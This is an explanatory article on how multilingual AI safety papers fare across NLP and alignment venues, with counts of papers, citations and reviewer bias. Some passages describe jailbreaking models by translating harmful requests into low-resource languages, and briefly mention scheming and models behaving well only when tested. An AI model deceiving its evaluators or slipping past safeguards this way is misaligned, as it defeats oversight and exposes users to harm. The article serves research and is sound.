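# The standing of multilingual safety papers in alignment research: venues, citations and careers

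## Multilingual safety research, alignment research and the measures of standing

Companies offer the same AI chatbots worldwide, but developers have built and tested most of the safeguards in English. Multilingual safety research tests or improves the safety of AI models in other languages. It includes studies of a single language, such as Korean or Hausa, and comparisons across dozens. Most of it comes out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that studies how computers handle human language. A separate community works on alignment, which means getting capable AI systems to pursue the goals people intend and to accept human oversight. The standing of multilingual safety research among alignment researchers is hard to observe directly, so outsiders have to infer it from where the papers appear, who cites them, who co-writes them and what positions their authors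 get.

### What the two fields study

Crossing your fingers wishes someone luck in the United States, but in parts of Vietnam it can be deeply offensive, especially to women. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected 288 such pairs of a gesture and a country and tested AI models on them. When they asked the image generator DALL-E 3 to show a friendly message, such as good luck, in a country where the American gesture for that message is offensive, it drew the American gesture 84.1% of the time.

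*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, recounts a case in which a model working in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, but it is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text to train models on. Other studies concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its safety training should make it refuse. In a 2023 experiment cited in the review, translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages got them past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of text.

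Those figures are old, and the gap has since shrunk, at least for the best models. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first multilingual safety benchmark, with prompts in ten languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and 37.4% of the Bengali ones. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score a perfect 1.00 both on English prompts and on a set in four languages. The twelve models that score below 1.00 do worse on the four-language set than on English, by 0.03 on average. Because English makes up a quarter of that set, the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger, about 0.04 on average and 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst case. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also found safeguards slightly weaker outside English, with jailbreak protection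 the weakest. Many low-resource languages, especially African ones, still have few benchmarks, so the size of their gap is largely unknown.

Core alignment research is concerned instead with what a capable system might do against its developers' wishes. Its researchers include the alignment teams of labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, staff at specialist non-profits, and writers on the Alignment Forum website. Arb Research's yearly map of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers technical work to keep future systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world" and leaves out misuse and policy. The research it lists includes designing protocols for getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it, reverse-engineering the computations inside a network, and testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an objective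 of its own while faking compliance.

"Safety" is a much wider word than that. In NLP it takes in toxic language, social bias, leaks of private data, false statements and misuse. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, sort the NLP literature under headings of this kind, and English-only papers outnumber the rest under every one of them. They also have a heading for alignment, but a loose one, which covers general methods for training models on human feedback. One study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues shows how far apart the two senses can be: it used such methods to cut toxic output by 99% in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. An NLP researcher would call that alignment. It has to do with toxicity, and hardly at all with whether a model accepts oversight. (A further line runs between researchers who identify with AI safety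 and those who identify with AI ethics, and multilingual work on bias can fall on the ethics side.)

Some work belongs to both fields. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) studies whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This is a core alignment problem because tests are worthless if a model behaves well only during them. The study translated 199 harmful English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and varied both the language and the evaluation context. Earlier Indic safety studies had varied only the language.

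### Where each field publishes

The main family of NLP conferences and workshops is named after the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It includes the association's annual meeting, also called ACL, as well as EMNLP, NAACL, EACL and AACL. Researchers write the family as \*ACL, with the asterisk as a wildcard. Papers can appear at three levels. The main conference is the most selective. Findings is a companion series for papers that merit publication but did not get a main-conference place. Workshops are small meetings on one topic, which choose their own papers and are usually the easiest to get into.

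Authors submitting to ACL's annual meeting first send their paper to a shared pool, ACL Rolling Review, where reviewers and an area chair assess it. They then decide whether to commit it to the conference, whose chairs make the final choice. Under ACL's *Main Conference* call for papers, papers the chairs don't accept for the main conference are automatically considered for Findings. For the 2026 meeting, ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026) reports 37 workshops and 12,148 submissions, of which 2,296 (18.9%) were accepted to the main conference and 2,163 (17.8%) to Findings. Of the 6,564 papers committed to the conference, 35% were accepted to the main conference and 33% to Findings.

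The two levels differ less sharply than the word "level" suggests. Findings began with EMNLP in 2020, whose chairs assumed that conferences were rejecting many papers of publishable standard. They wanted to separate the judgement that a paper deserves publication from the ranking of papers for conference places. *EMNLP Findings* (2020), an open letter to the chairs, objected that reviewing is too imprecise to separate the two. The 2026 chairs say that they also wanted a balanced programme and gave priority to mature work, so a paper may be in Findings because of its topic.

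The main venues for machine learning in general are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.5%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 (26.6%). These rates do not show that ACL is harder to get into, because ACL counts papers whose authors never went on to the second stage. NLP also has regional conferences, some of them in the \*ACL family. The Asian one, IJCNLP-AACL, drew 1,456 submissions in 2025, which its organiser, the Asian federation AFNLP (2025), puts at 2.6 times the previous AACL record.

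Alignment researchers also publish at the main ML venues, but much of their work appears as preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review), on the labs' own web pages, or on the Alignment Forum. To compile its map, Arb Research went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv and every Alignment Forum post of the year. A count of conference papers alone would miss part of the field. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) left preprints out of its study of who works with whom, partly because they haven't been peer reviewed and partly because many later reappear as conference papers.

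The Alignment Forum is a moderated website where alignment researchers post and discuss work without formal peer review. The team behind LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site, launched it in 2018 and still runs it. The FAQ on AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* page argues for a forum over journals and conferences because publication is immediate and readers rate quality by voting. In 2021, only about 50 to 100 members could post without review, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify for membership. Other people's posts enter a queue, and according to a notice to non-members on the AI Alignment Forum, moderators accept or reject them within three days. The posts appear on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever the moderators decide. By comparison, researchers who submitted papers to ACL in early January 2026 heard back in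 early April.

### Four signs of standing

Place of publication is the easiest sign of standing to collect. It shows that reviewers and chairs in one field compared a paper with others and accepted it. Acceptance at ACL means that NLP reviewers thought well of a paper, but an alignment researcher who never opens the proceedings had no part in the decision. Publication records also leave out rejected papers, a limitation Yong and colleagues acknowledge in their own survey. This omission matters because reviewers may reject papers on different languages for different reasons. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) describe language-of-study bias, in which a reviewer judges a paper by the language it studies and not by its scientific merit. One reviewer in their collection wanted a paper on Korean, which made no claims beyond Korean, to test its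 method on Japanese as well.

A citation count is the number of later works that list a paper among their references, and it is a rough measure of use. A passing mention in a string of ten references counts as much as a paper built on the cited result. Authors do not always read what they cite, and some references are invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference among those at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the ACL chairs removed more than 100 papers for the same fault after accepting them. Invented references seldom inflate a real paper's count, since they point to works that do not exist, but they undermine the assumption that authors have read what they cite.

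Co-authorship takes more commitment than citation, since co-authors have usually discussed their paper for months. Partly for this reason, Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations, which they consider noisy. They drew a co-authorship network, a graph that links researchers who have written papers together, and measured its homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. A high share doesn't always reflect a preference for one's own group. If 90% of the people in a network belong to group A and 10% to group B, and they pair up at random, the chance that a link joins two members of the same group is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Researchers therefore compare the observed share with the share they get after shuffling the group labels.

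Even a real preference may not reflect an intellectual judgment. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) found strong racial homophily in computer science among White, East Asian and Indian authors. If a team in Nairobi and an alignment group in San Francisco have never written a paper together, distance and not knowing each other may explain it better than a low opinion of the work.

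The remaining sign of standing is selection for fellowships, training programmes and jobs. Selecting someone takes more commitment than citing a paper, because the organisation spends money and staff time on that person. But selection is evidence about the person, and a lab that hires someone who wrote a paper on jailbreaks in Zulu may have wanted their engineering skills. Unsuccessful applicants also leave no public trace, so even a long list of people who moved from multilingual work into alignment posts gives no rate of success.

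### Cited often, and cited by whom

Whether a paper has many citations is easily confused with whether those citations come from core alignment researchers.

A hypothetical paper on jailbreaks in low-resource languages has 300 citations, which makes it a success by the ordinary standards of the field. Only 3 of them come from core alignment research, and the rest come from NLP, security and studies of particular languages. Another hypothetical paper, on detecting scheming, has 40 citations, 20 of them from core alignment research. Ranking the two by total citations would put the jailbreak paper first, even though the scheming paper has the higher standing in alignment research.

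The 3 citations from core alignment researchers are 1% of the total, and whether that is low depends on how many papers these researchers write. If they write 2% of the papers that could reasonably cite the jailbreak study, an even spread of citations would include 6 from them, twice the actual number. If they write 0.1%, an even spread would include only 0.3, so 3 would be ten times the expected number and would suggest that a small community had given the study a lot of its attention.

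Separating a paper's citations from core alignment research from its other citations is laborious. Citation databases report totals, but someone has to judge which citing works count as core alignment research, because "alignment" is used loosely in NLP. Databases also work mainly from the reference lists of papers, so they may miss an Alignment Forum post that discusses a multilingual study at length and links to it. A low count of alignment citations can therefore understate the attention a paper got.

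## Counts of where multilingual safety papers appear

The most complete count of multilingual safety papers is the survey by Yong and colleagues, published in the main conference of EMNLP 2025. It covers only the \*ACL venues and stops at 2024. Other kinds of venue have only partial counts, most of them from literature reviews with other purposes. The \*ACL numbers are good enough to establish how much of the safety literature at those venues concerns languages other than English, but they are less useful for judging whether that share is falling or whether conferences exclude such work.

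### The survey of \*ACL papers

The survey's five authors, from Brown University and Cohere Labs (the research arm of the AI company Cohere), had all published on multilingual safety before, and the survey is partly a call for more of it. They searched every \*ACL conference and workshop from 2020 to 2024 for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and found nearly 300. After checking these by hand, they discarded the 28% that weren't about the safety of language models. They labelled the rest by topic and as English only, a single language other than English, or multilingual (two or more languages). If a paper didn't say which languages it covered, they looked at its training and test data.

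To check the labels, four pairs of annotators each took a different set of 20 papers, and both members of a pair labelled every paper in their set. The team measured agreement on most labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.83 for a paper's topic, 0.81 for whether it covers any language other than English, and 0.80 for whether it names its languages. For the list of languages, the team divided the number of languages on both annotators' lists by the number on at least one. If one person listed Hindi and Tamil and the other Hindi, Tamil and Thai, the score would be two thirds. This score averaged 0.96. The language labels, on which everything below depends, are fairly reliable, but agreement on topic varied more from pair to pair.

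The keyword filter is a bigger worry. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues decided against keyword search for *SafetyPrompts*, their review of safety datasets presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, because much relevant work, such as datasets of toxic conversations, never uses the word "safety". Research on hate speech and offensive language covers many languages and often uses only those terms, so the filter may have missed more non-English papers than English ones, though this can't be checked from the survey.

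Adding up the survey's yearly counts gives 218 papers:

| Year | English only | Other languages | Gap | Share covering other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |
| All years | 169 | 49 | 120 | 22% |

### Whether the gap is widening

Yong and colleagues call the language gap "significant and growing", and it did grow in absolute terms, with English-only papers leading by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But safety research as a whole also grew rapidly, and the gap between two unequal numbers widens even when both grow by the same factor. From 2023 to 2024, English-only papers multiplied by 4.5 and the others by 4.4, so the share covering other languages barely changed.

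The earlier shares vary widely because the counts are small. One more non-English paper in 2020 would have raised that year's share from 14% to 25%. Pooling 2020 to 2022 gives 6 papers out of 31, or 19%, against 23% for the last two years together. The difference might be a slight improvement or noise, but the data don't support the further remark that growth was "disproportionately concentrated in English-only research". The annual count rose by 146 papers between 2020 and 2024, and papers covering another language made up 34 of that increase, which is also 23%.

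Multilingual safety research, then, grew about as fast as the rest of the field during the boom. A separate count, of datasets instead of papers, found a similar share of just over a fifth, though the team searched in a quite different way. Röttger and colleagues collected 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. They started from their own list, asked researchers online for additions and then followed references. Of these datasets, 31 (22%) include a language other than English. Ten are only in Chinese, five are in one other language each (Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French), and 16 combine English with at least one other language.

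Neither count goes past 2024. The survey expressed hope that a repeat a year later would show improvement, but its figures are still in use. In October 2026, *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) cited them for the claim that safety research neglects languages other than English. Much new work has certainly appeared. Lemofouet and colleagues' review of studies on low-resource languages lists 48 publications on multilingual safety in its references, and 42 of them are dated 2025 or 2026. English-only work has presumably grown as well, so these dates don't show whether the multilingual share has changed.

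### Which languages and topics

English appears in nearly ten times as many of the surveyed papers as Chinese, which comes second. Most other languages appear only alongside others. Yong and colleagues plotted how often researchers study each language against the average number of languages in the papers that include it, and found that even Arabic and Spanish appear mainly in large comparisons. Afrikaans is in a single paper, along with about 30 other languages. A paper like that can show that a model's safeguards are weaker in Afrikaans, but it has no room to examine what counts as an insult or a threat in the language. Yong and colleagues praise two exceptions, a study of disinformation in Bulgarian social media and one of offensive language in Nepali.

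*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) found a similar skew among the datasets in 43 multilingual safety papers. Together the datasets cover 111 languages. Chinese is in 22, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog are in one each.

The gap between English and other languages is largest in jailbreaking and in what the \*ACL survey calls alignment. These topics are also the closest to alignment researchers' interests, although the survey's alignment category is loose. Privacy and policy have almost no multilingual work. Yong and colleagues connect the shortage with "square-one bias", an older finding that when NLP researchers look beyond accuracy, they tend to add one concern at a time, such as safety, interpretability or coverage of more languages. Multilingual safety research has to address both safety and language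 coverage.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention that the language they study is English, while every paper in the other two groups names its languages. NLP researchers call the practice of always naming the language Bender's rule, after the linguist Emily Bender. Omitting the label could affect papers' standing as well as documentation. Readers take an unlabeled result about English as a result about language models, but they take the same result in Korean as one about Korean, so a researcher looking for general findings may pass over the Korean result.

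### Workshops: welcome or barrier

Yong and colleagues found in their survey that 17.0% of English-only safety papers appeared in workshops, compared with 19.2% of multilingual papers and 25.0% of papers on a single non-English language. They describe papers in the last group as 46% "relatively more likely" to appear in workshops than English-only papers. The 46% is a relative increase, and the absolute difference is eight percentage points. The other three quarters of the papers on a single non-English language appeared in conferences.

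Those percentages are based on few papers. The survey gives no counts here, but they can be worked out. At most 49 papers fall outside the English-only group, and with so few, the only fraction that rounds to 19.2% is 5 out of 26. That leaves about 24 papers on a single non-English language, 6 of them in workshops. (The total of 50 is one more than in the yearly counts, so a paper must have been miscounted somewhere.) At the English-only rate, 4 of the 24 would have been in workshops, so the 46% amounts to a difference of two papers. Even if workshops took single-language papers at the English-only rate, 6 or more of 24 would appear there about one time in five. Multilingual papers went to workshops hardly more often than English-only ones.

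In their May 2025 preprint, Yong and colleagues concluded that non-English safety research "faces a higher barrier to entry at prestigious conferences", with workshops as the more accessible alternative. The version that EMNLP published in November gives this barrier as only one possible reason these papers appear at workshops. Another is that workshops may be better at fostering new areas of research. The softer wording is right, because publication records can't distinguish between the two explanations. A paper that a conference rejected and a workshop then accepted looks the same in those records as one submitted only to a workshop.

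Some authors have good reason to prefer a workshop. The survey mentions one on gender bias in NLP and another on safety for conversational AI, and someone who has measured gender stereotypes in Marathi, for example, will find more interested readers at the gender bias workshop than in a general session. But reviewers do sometimes hold a paper's language against it, as the cases that Barkhordar and colleagues collected show. Measuring how much of the difference comes from rejection would require the language of each submission, accepted or rejected. Authors can already enter the languages they study in a form field when they submit through OpenReview, which \*ACL uses, but the field is private. Yong and colleagues ask \*ACL to make it public. They also suggest special conference tracks on multilingual safety.

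The survey divides papers only into conferences and workshops. It doesn't show whether non-English safety papers appear in Findings more often than in the main conference. That comparison would be a better test of a barrier, because \*ACL chairs choose between the two from the same pool of papers.

### The main ML venues

Yong and colleagues left out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR because they believed the \*ACL venues had more linguistically diverse work. If they were right, the non-English share of safety papers is lower at the ML conferences than at the \*ACL venues, and 22% overstates the share for safety research as a whole. This matters for standing in alignment research because alignment researchers publish at the main ML venues when they go through peer review.

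Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for those three conferences. Doing it by hand would be laborious, because NeurIPS (2025) lists 63 workshops for one year, on top of thousands of conference papers. Running the same keyword filter over an existing set of abstracts would give a first estimate. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), a study of whether NLP researchers are moving to ML conferences, combined six databases into a corpus that started from 141,710 papers at \*ACL, ML and general AI venues, and retrieved their abstracts. If NLP researchers are moving, a count of \*ACL papers alone will also miss more of the field each year.

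Literature reviews give some idea of where multilingual safety papers appear. Krasnodębska and colleagues at the Polish research institute NASK searched Google Scholar in May 2025 and got about 2,500 results. They screened the first ten pages, added candidates from the dataset review by Röttger and colleagues and from an AI search tool, and read the remaining 68 studies in full. They kept 43, published between June 2021 and June 2025. Thirteen are preprints. Six appeared in Findings, four at ACL, three at EMNLP, two at NAACL and three at ICLR. None appeared in the main conference at NeurIPS or ICML, although two were at a NeurIPS workshop. One of the three ICLR papers, SORRY-Bench, is a general test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and translation is just one of the ways it varies its prompts.

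Lemofouet and colleagues did not include a table of venues, but their reference list gives the venue of nearly every work. The table below compares a tally of the 48 publications on multilingual safety in that list with the other two reviews.

| Where the work appeared | All safety datasets (Röttger and colleagues) | Multilingual safety papers (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | Multilingual safety works cited by Lemofouet and colleagues |
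|---|---|---|---|
| \*ACL conferences and workshops | 68 (47%) | 17 (40%) | 18 (38%) |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences | 33 (23%) | 3 (7%) | 2 (4%) |
| Preprint, blog post or no venue given | 32 (22%) | 13 (30%) | 23 (48%) |
| Anywhere else | 11 (8%) | 10 (23%) | 5 (10%) |
| Total | 144 | 43 | 48 |

Only the second row bears on alignment. Excluding preprints, blog posts and works without a venue, the three big ML conferences published 29% of the safety datasets, most of which are in English, compared with 10% of the papers in the NASK review and 8% of those in the low-resource list. At the datasets' rate, about nine of the 30 published papers in the NASK review would have appeared at those conferences, but only three did.

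These counts are decent evidence that multilingual safety work is scarcer at the main ML venues than safety work in general, but several problems weaken it. The first column counts datasets, while the others count papers. The reviews overlap, since the NASK team drew candidates from the dataset review. The team also aimed to exclude papers on a single language, but their tables include a Chinese-only dataset and a French-only one. Preprint labels also go out of date. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite PolyGuard, a moderation tool for 17 languages, as a preprint, while Lemofouet and colleagues cite it as a paper at COLM, a newer conference on language modelling. Some of the 2026 preprints may well be under review at an ML conference.

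ML conferences publish multilingual safety papers too. ICLR accepted a study of multilingual jailbreaks in 2024 and, in 2026, a method for training a model to behave consistently across languages without example answers in each one. Röttger and colleagues also noticed safety datasets shifting slightly from \*ACL towards ML venues and preprints. They did not break venue down by language, but their published spreadsheet records both, so cross-tabulating them would take an afternoon.

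### Regional conferences and African languages

The reference list of Lemofouet and colleagues includes one paper from the Asian conference, IJCNLP-AACL, which met in Mumbai in 2025. The paper describes CultureGuard, a safety classifier trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. A second paper, on aligning models in Hindi, comes from a workshop on Indian languages in the same city. Two multilingual safety papers on the list appeared at the European conference, EACL, which met in Rabat, Morocco, in 2026. One of them, in the industry track, is a jailbreak benchmark for 12 South Asian languages. The NASK review also appeared at EACL that year. Two of the papers it covers came from workshops at LREC-COLING, one on cyberbullying and aggression and the other on data for Indian languages. LREC-COLING has long published language datasets.

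African languages have the weakest publication record. Lemofouet and colleagues describe three safety benchmarks for them: UbuntuGuard, which tests models against policies written for African settings; LSR, which checks whether refusals hold up in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala; and Uhura, which covers truthfulness and safety. They list all three as preprints. Their review included only English-language studies in the major academic databases, and they warn that they may have missed locally published work.

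Expertise in low-resource languages exists, but most of it has gone into subjects other than safety. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, found by searching \*ACL, ML and AI conferences, preprint servers and technical reports. Of these, 27 test safety and 10 test general abilities such as answering questions. Low-resource languages are the main target of 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks. The review included ability benchmarks as a methodological comparison and did not try to collect all of them, so the first figure partly reflects which ones it picked. The safety figure is more informative, because the review included safety benchmarks whether or not they covered low-resource languages.

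Mustafa and Wu find, for example, that AfriQA, a question-answering benchmark, and AfriHate, a hate speech benchmark, belong to largely separate literatures, although both draw on Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages. A safety researcher who reads only the safety papers would miss the people with the most experience of collecting data in these languages.

### Forum posts

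None of these counts includes posts on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong. Krasnodębska and colleagues accepted only articles, conference and workshop papers, and preprints, which ruled out Forum posts regardless of quality. Röttger and colleagues were less strict about format because they were collecting datasets, and four of their 144 datasets came with nothing more formal than a blog post.

A search for "multilingual" would not count Forum posts accurately. It would miss a post that translates a few prompts into Zulu to make a point about how safety training generalises, and would include posts that only link to somebody else's paper. The count would also need a denominator, such as all posts on jailbreaks in the same period, just as a gap of 83 papers means little without the total number of papers.

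### A prize at NeurIPS

Prizes are a clearer sign of a paper's standing than acceptance, because judges choose the winners from papers already accepted. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, reported the GPT-4 translation experiment described earlier. Brown CS's *Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini, And Stephen Bach Earn A Socially Responsible Language* reports that the paper won the best paper award, out of 121 submissions, at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at that year's NeurIPS. Yong and Bach later wrote the \*ACL survey with three colleagues at Cohere Labs.

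The award came from SoLaR, a workshop at one of the main ML venues rather than an NLP conference, so the paper impressed people outside the usual audience for multilingual work, though not necessarily alignment researchers. SoLaR was meeting for the first time, and Brown CS describes it as an interdisciplinary gathering concerned with fairness, equity, accountability and transparency as well as safety. That places it at least as close to AI ethics as to alignment.

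The prize also makes it harder to treat workshops as the place for weaker papers. The NASK team and Lemofouet and colleagues both cite the jailbreak study as a SoLaR paper, so the venue counts above include it among the papers outside the main conferences.

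## How reviewers treat papers on languages other than English

Non-English safety papers appear at workshops slightly more often than English ones, but publication records can't show whether reviewers are responsible. The reviews are better evidence. Barkhordar and colleagues searched 15,645 reviews of NLP papers for language-of-study bias and found it about 40 times as often in reviews of papers on a single non-English language as in reviews of papers on English. The ratio falls to about 30 without unearned praise, which they also count as bias. Their definition of bias explains some, but not all, of the remaining difference.

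### What the guidelines already forbid

Reviewers who mark a paper down for studying a language other than English are breaking a rule several years old. In 2020 the organisers of EMNLP included this on a published list of bad reasons for rejecting a paper. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing pool, later adopted and extended the list. NLP researchers call this kind of reviewing "lazy thinking", which means dismissing a paper on a rule of thumb instead of reading it carefully.

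The tenth of the 16 entries now on ACL Rolling Review's list for reviewers addresses the complaint that a method tested only on some non-English language may not generalise. ACL Rolling Review replies that the same is true of research tested only on English, and that work on any single language has practical and theoretical value. According to two other entries, a paper on a niche topic can still deserve a place in the main conference, and authors need only enough evidence for the claims they make, so reviewers should list requests for more as suggestions, not weaknesses. Reviewers should, however, object when authors claim more than their sample supports. It is therefore fair to ask for results in further languages if the authors say their method works for any language, but not if they claim nothing beyond the one they studied.

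Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews that break these rules, and the area chair considers the reports. In May 2025, ACL also introduced penalties that can bar a reviewer from submitting papers in the next cycle. These penalties target extremely terse, unprofessional or machine-written reviews, so a polite demand for English results is unlikely to trigger them.

It is hard to say how often reviewers break the rules. ACL 2023 let authors flag problems in their reviews, and Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) counted the complaints in their *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*. The largest group, 678 of 2,782 (about 24%), concerned heuristics such as "not novel" and "too simple". Papers on language bias cite this figure as background, but it is easy to misread because it is a share of complaints and covers all the heuristics, with no separate count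 for language. Those 678 complaints equal 5.4% of the conference's 12,606 reviews. Authors also complained mostly about reviews with low scores, and some were probably unhappy with the verdict rather than the review.

*LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the heuristics more finely, into 16 kinds of lazy thinking. GPT-4 extracted suspicious passages from 684 ACL Rolling Review reviews, and experts labelled 500 of them by kind. In one passage, a reviewer objected that a method had been evaluated only on German data. The three most common kinds were, in order, unjustified demands for extra experiments, unsupported claims that the work wasn't novel, and complaints about the authors' English. Complaints about the language studied were less common.

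The two experts, PhD students with reviewing experience, often disagreed. Their kappa was only 0.31 with the official list and rose to 0.52 with clearer descriptions and worked examples. If trained annotators can't agree on which rule a passage breaks, area chairs will struggle to enforce the rules. The annotators also saw the review but not the paper. This matters most for the language rule, because whether a request for more languages is fair depends on the paper's claims.

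### Labelling reviews against a paper's own claims

Barkhordar and colleagues started from public reviews for EMNLP 2023, EMNLP 2024 and ACL 2025. Because biased comments are rare, a random sample would have contained hardly any, so they used language models to pick out passages that looked biased and added others that the models considered harmless. This produced 534 segments, typically a sentence or clause each. They also gave their annotators the reviewed papers.

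At least three people with a background in NLP labelled each segment as negative bias, positive bias, no bias or in need of more context. Positive bias means praising a paper for its choice of language without engaging with the work, as in the comment "More work in low-resource languages is always good." Agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, and the annotators' votes were split on 89 segments. The team dropped five segments that needed more context. The remaining 529 make up a dataset called LOBSTER, with 73 cases of negative bias, 17 of positive bias and 439 of no bias. The models had flagged 299 candidates for negative bias, about four times as many as the annotators confirmed.

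Positive bias can be hard to tell apart from legitimate credit. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that a high-quality resource for a language that lacks one may be a significant contribution even if it isn't novel or exciting. A reviewer who gives such credit in one short sentence could be labeled as positively biased.

The team then tested six language models as classifiers, giving each the full review and the paper's title and abstract. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a macro F1 of 87.37 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 gives all three labels equal weight, however rare they are. A classifier that always answered "no bias" would be right for 83% of the segments but would score only 30. Gemini made 34 errors in the 529 segments, and it missed bias more often than it raised false alarms.

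That score is probably somewhat too high. Barkhordar and colleagues improved the prompt over several rounds and evaluated the models on all of LOBSTER, and they don't mention a held-out portion. Since earlier models had picked the candidates, the test also likely contains few examples of the kinds of bias that language models tend to overlook.

### Rates by language

Gemini then labelled 15,645 reviews of 7,906 papers from six NLP review cycles between 2023 and 2025. The percentages below for negative and positive bias are calculated from the published counts.

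| What the paper studies | Reviews | Any bias | Negative bias | Positive bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language other than English | 676 | 100 (14.8%) | 71 (10.5%) | 31 (4.6%) |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 (4.2%) | 51 (2.7%) | 31 (1.6%) |
| English | 12,125 | 45 (0.4%) | 43 (0.4%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| "Multilingual", with no languages named | 595 | 2 (0.3%) | 1 (0.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| No natural language | 336 | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.3%) | 0 |

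(Four reviews contain both kinds of bias, so some rows add up to more than the total.)

The headline ratio of 40 comes from comparing the share of biased reviews in the two groups, 100 of 676 (14.8%) and 45 of 12,125 (0.37%). But nearly a third of the biased reviews in the first group contain unearned praise, and an author worried about rejection cares about negative bias. For negative bias alone, the rates are 71 of 676 (10.5%) and 43 of 12,125 (0.35%), a ratio of 30. Because the counts are small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 43.

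The absolute rate may be more useful to an author. If a paper on one non-English language has three reviewers, each with a 10.5% chance of writing a negatively biased review, there is a 28% chance that at least one will. Most such papers would therefore receive no negatively biased reviews, but an author who submits several papers will probably receive at least one.

Reviews of papers on Chinese make up more than half of the reviews in the first row, and 8.8% of them contain negative bias. The rate for all the other languages together is 12.3% (40 of 324). Individually, these languages have too few reviews for a reliable rate. Seven of the 36 reviews of papers on German show negative bias, as do three of the 28 on Japanese. Positive bias seemed especially common for some low-resource languages, including Swahili and Marathi, but those numbers are also small.

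### Four patterns of negative bias

Barkhordar and colleagues read the 73 negative cases in LOBSTER and found four patterns. In the most common, at 62%, reviewers demand generality, faulting a paper for not covering more languages although its authors never claimed that their results would apply to other languages. One reviewer complained that a method had been tried only on Chinese and not on other languages written without spaces between words.

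In 16% of cases the reviewer accepts that the work is sound but dismisses its impact, because few people use the language or because adapting a method to a new language does not seem novel. This is hard to spot, since it often sits beside sincere praise. Another 12% question the choice of language. "Why restricting it to Sanskrit?" asked one reviewer, who pointed out that German also forms compounds freely. In the remaining 9%, the reviewer treats English as the standard and wants English results before trusting the others. (The percentages fit a total of 74 cases, one more than the stated 73, so one segment may show two patterns.)

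The kinds of criticism vary with the language studied. Gemini also sorted the negative reviews in the larger set. Demands for generality made up 40 of the 43 for English papers and 45 of the 69 for papers on a single language other than English. The other 24 reviews in the second group dismissed the paper's impact, questioned the choice of language or treated English as the standard.

### How the definition affects the ratio

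Whether a demand for more languages counts as bias depends on how the authors describe their paper. Gemini's instructions were to treat the demand as valid criticism if the authors claim broad applicability or do not clearly limit their scope. Authors who work on Korean nearly always name the language, which limits their scope, but those who work on English often don't, as in half of the English-only safety papers in the \*ACL survey. The same request for results in Hindi can therefore count as bias against a Korean paper and as valid criticism of an English one.

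This is a sensible reading of the guidelines, because it is fair to ask for more languages when a paper makes general claims from English data alone. But the factor of 30 therefore doesn't measure how much more often reviewers ask for additional languages when a paper studies a language other than English. Reviewers may make the same request fairly often for papers on English without it being counted. The low rate for papers that call themselves multilingual without naming any languages fits this explanation, though Barkhordar and colleagues also suggest that vague wording may protect a paper from the most common complaint. Counting every request for more languages, fair or unfair, would show how much of the ratio comes from the definition.

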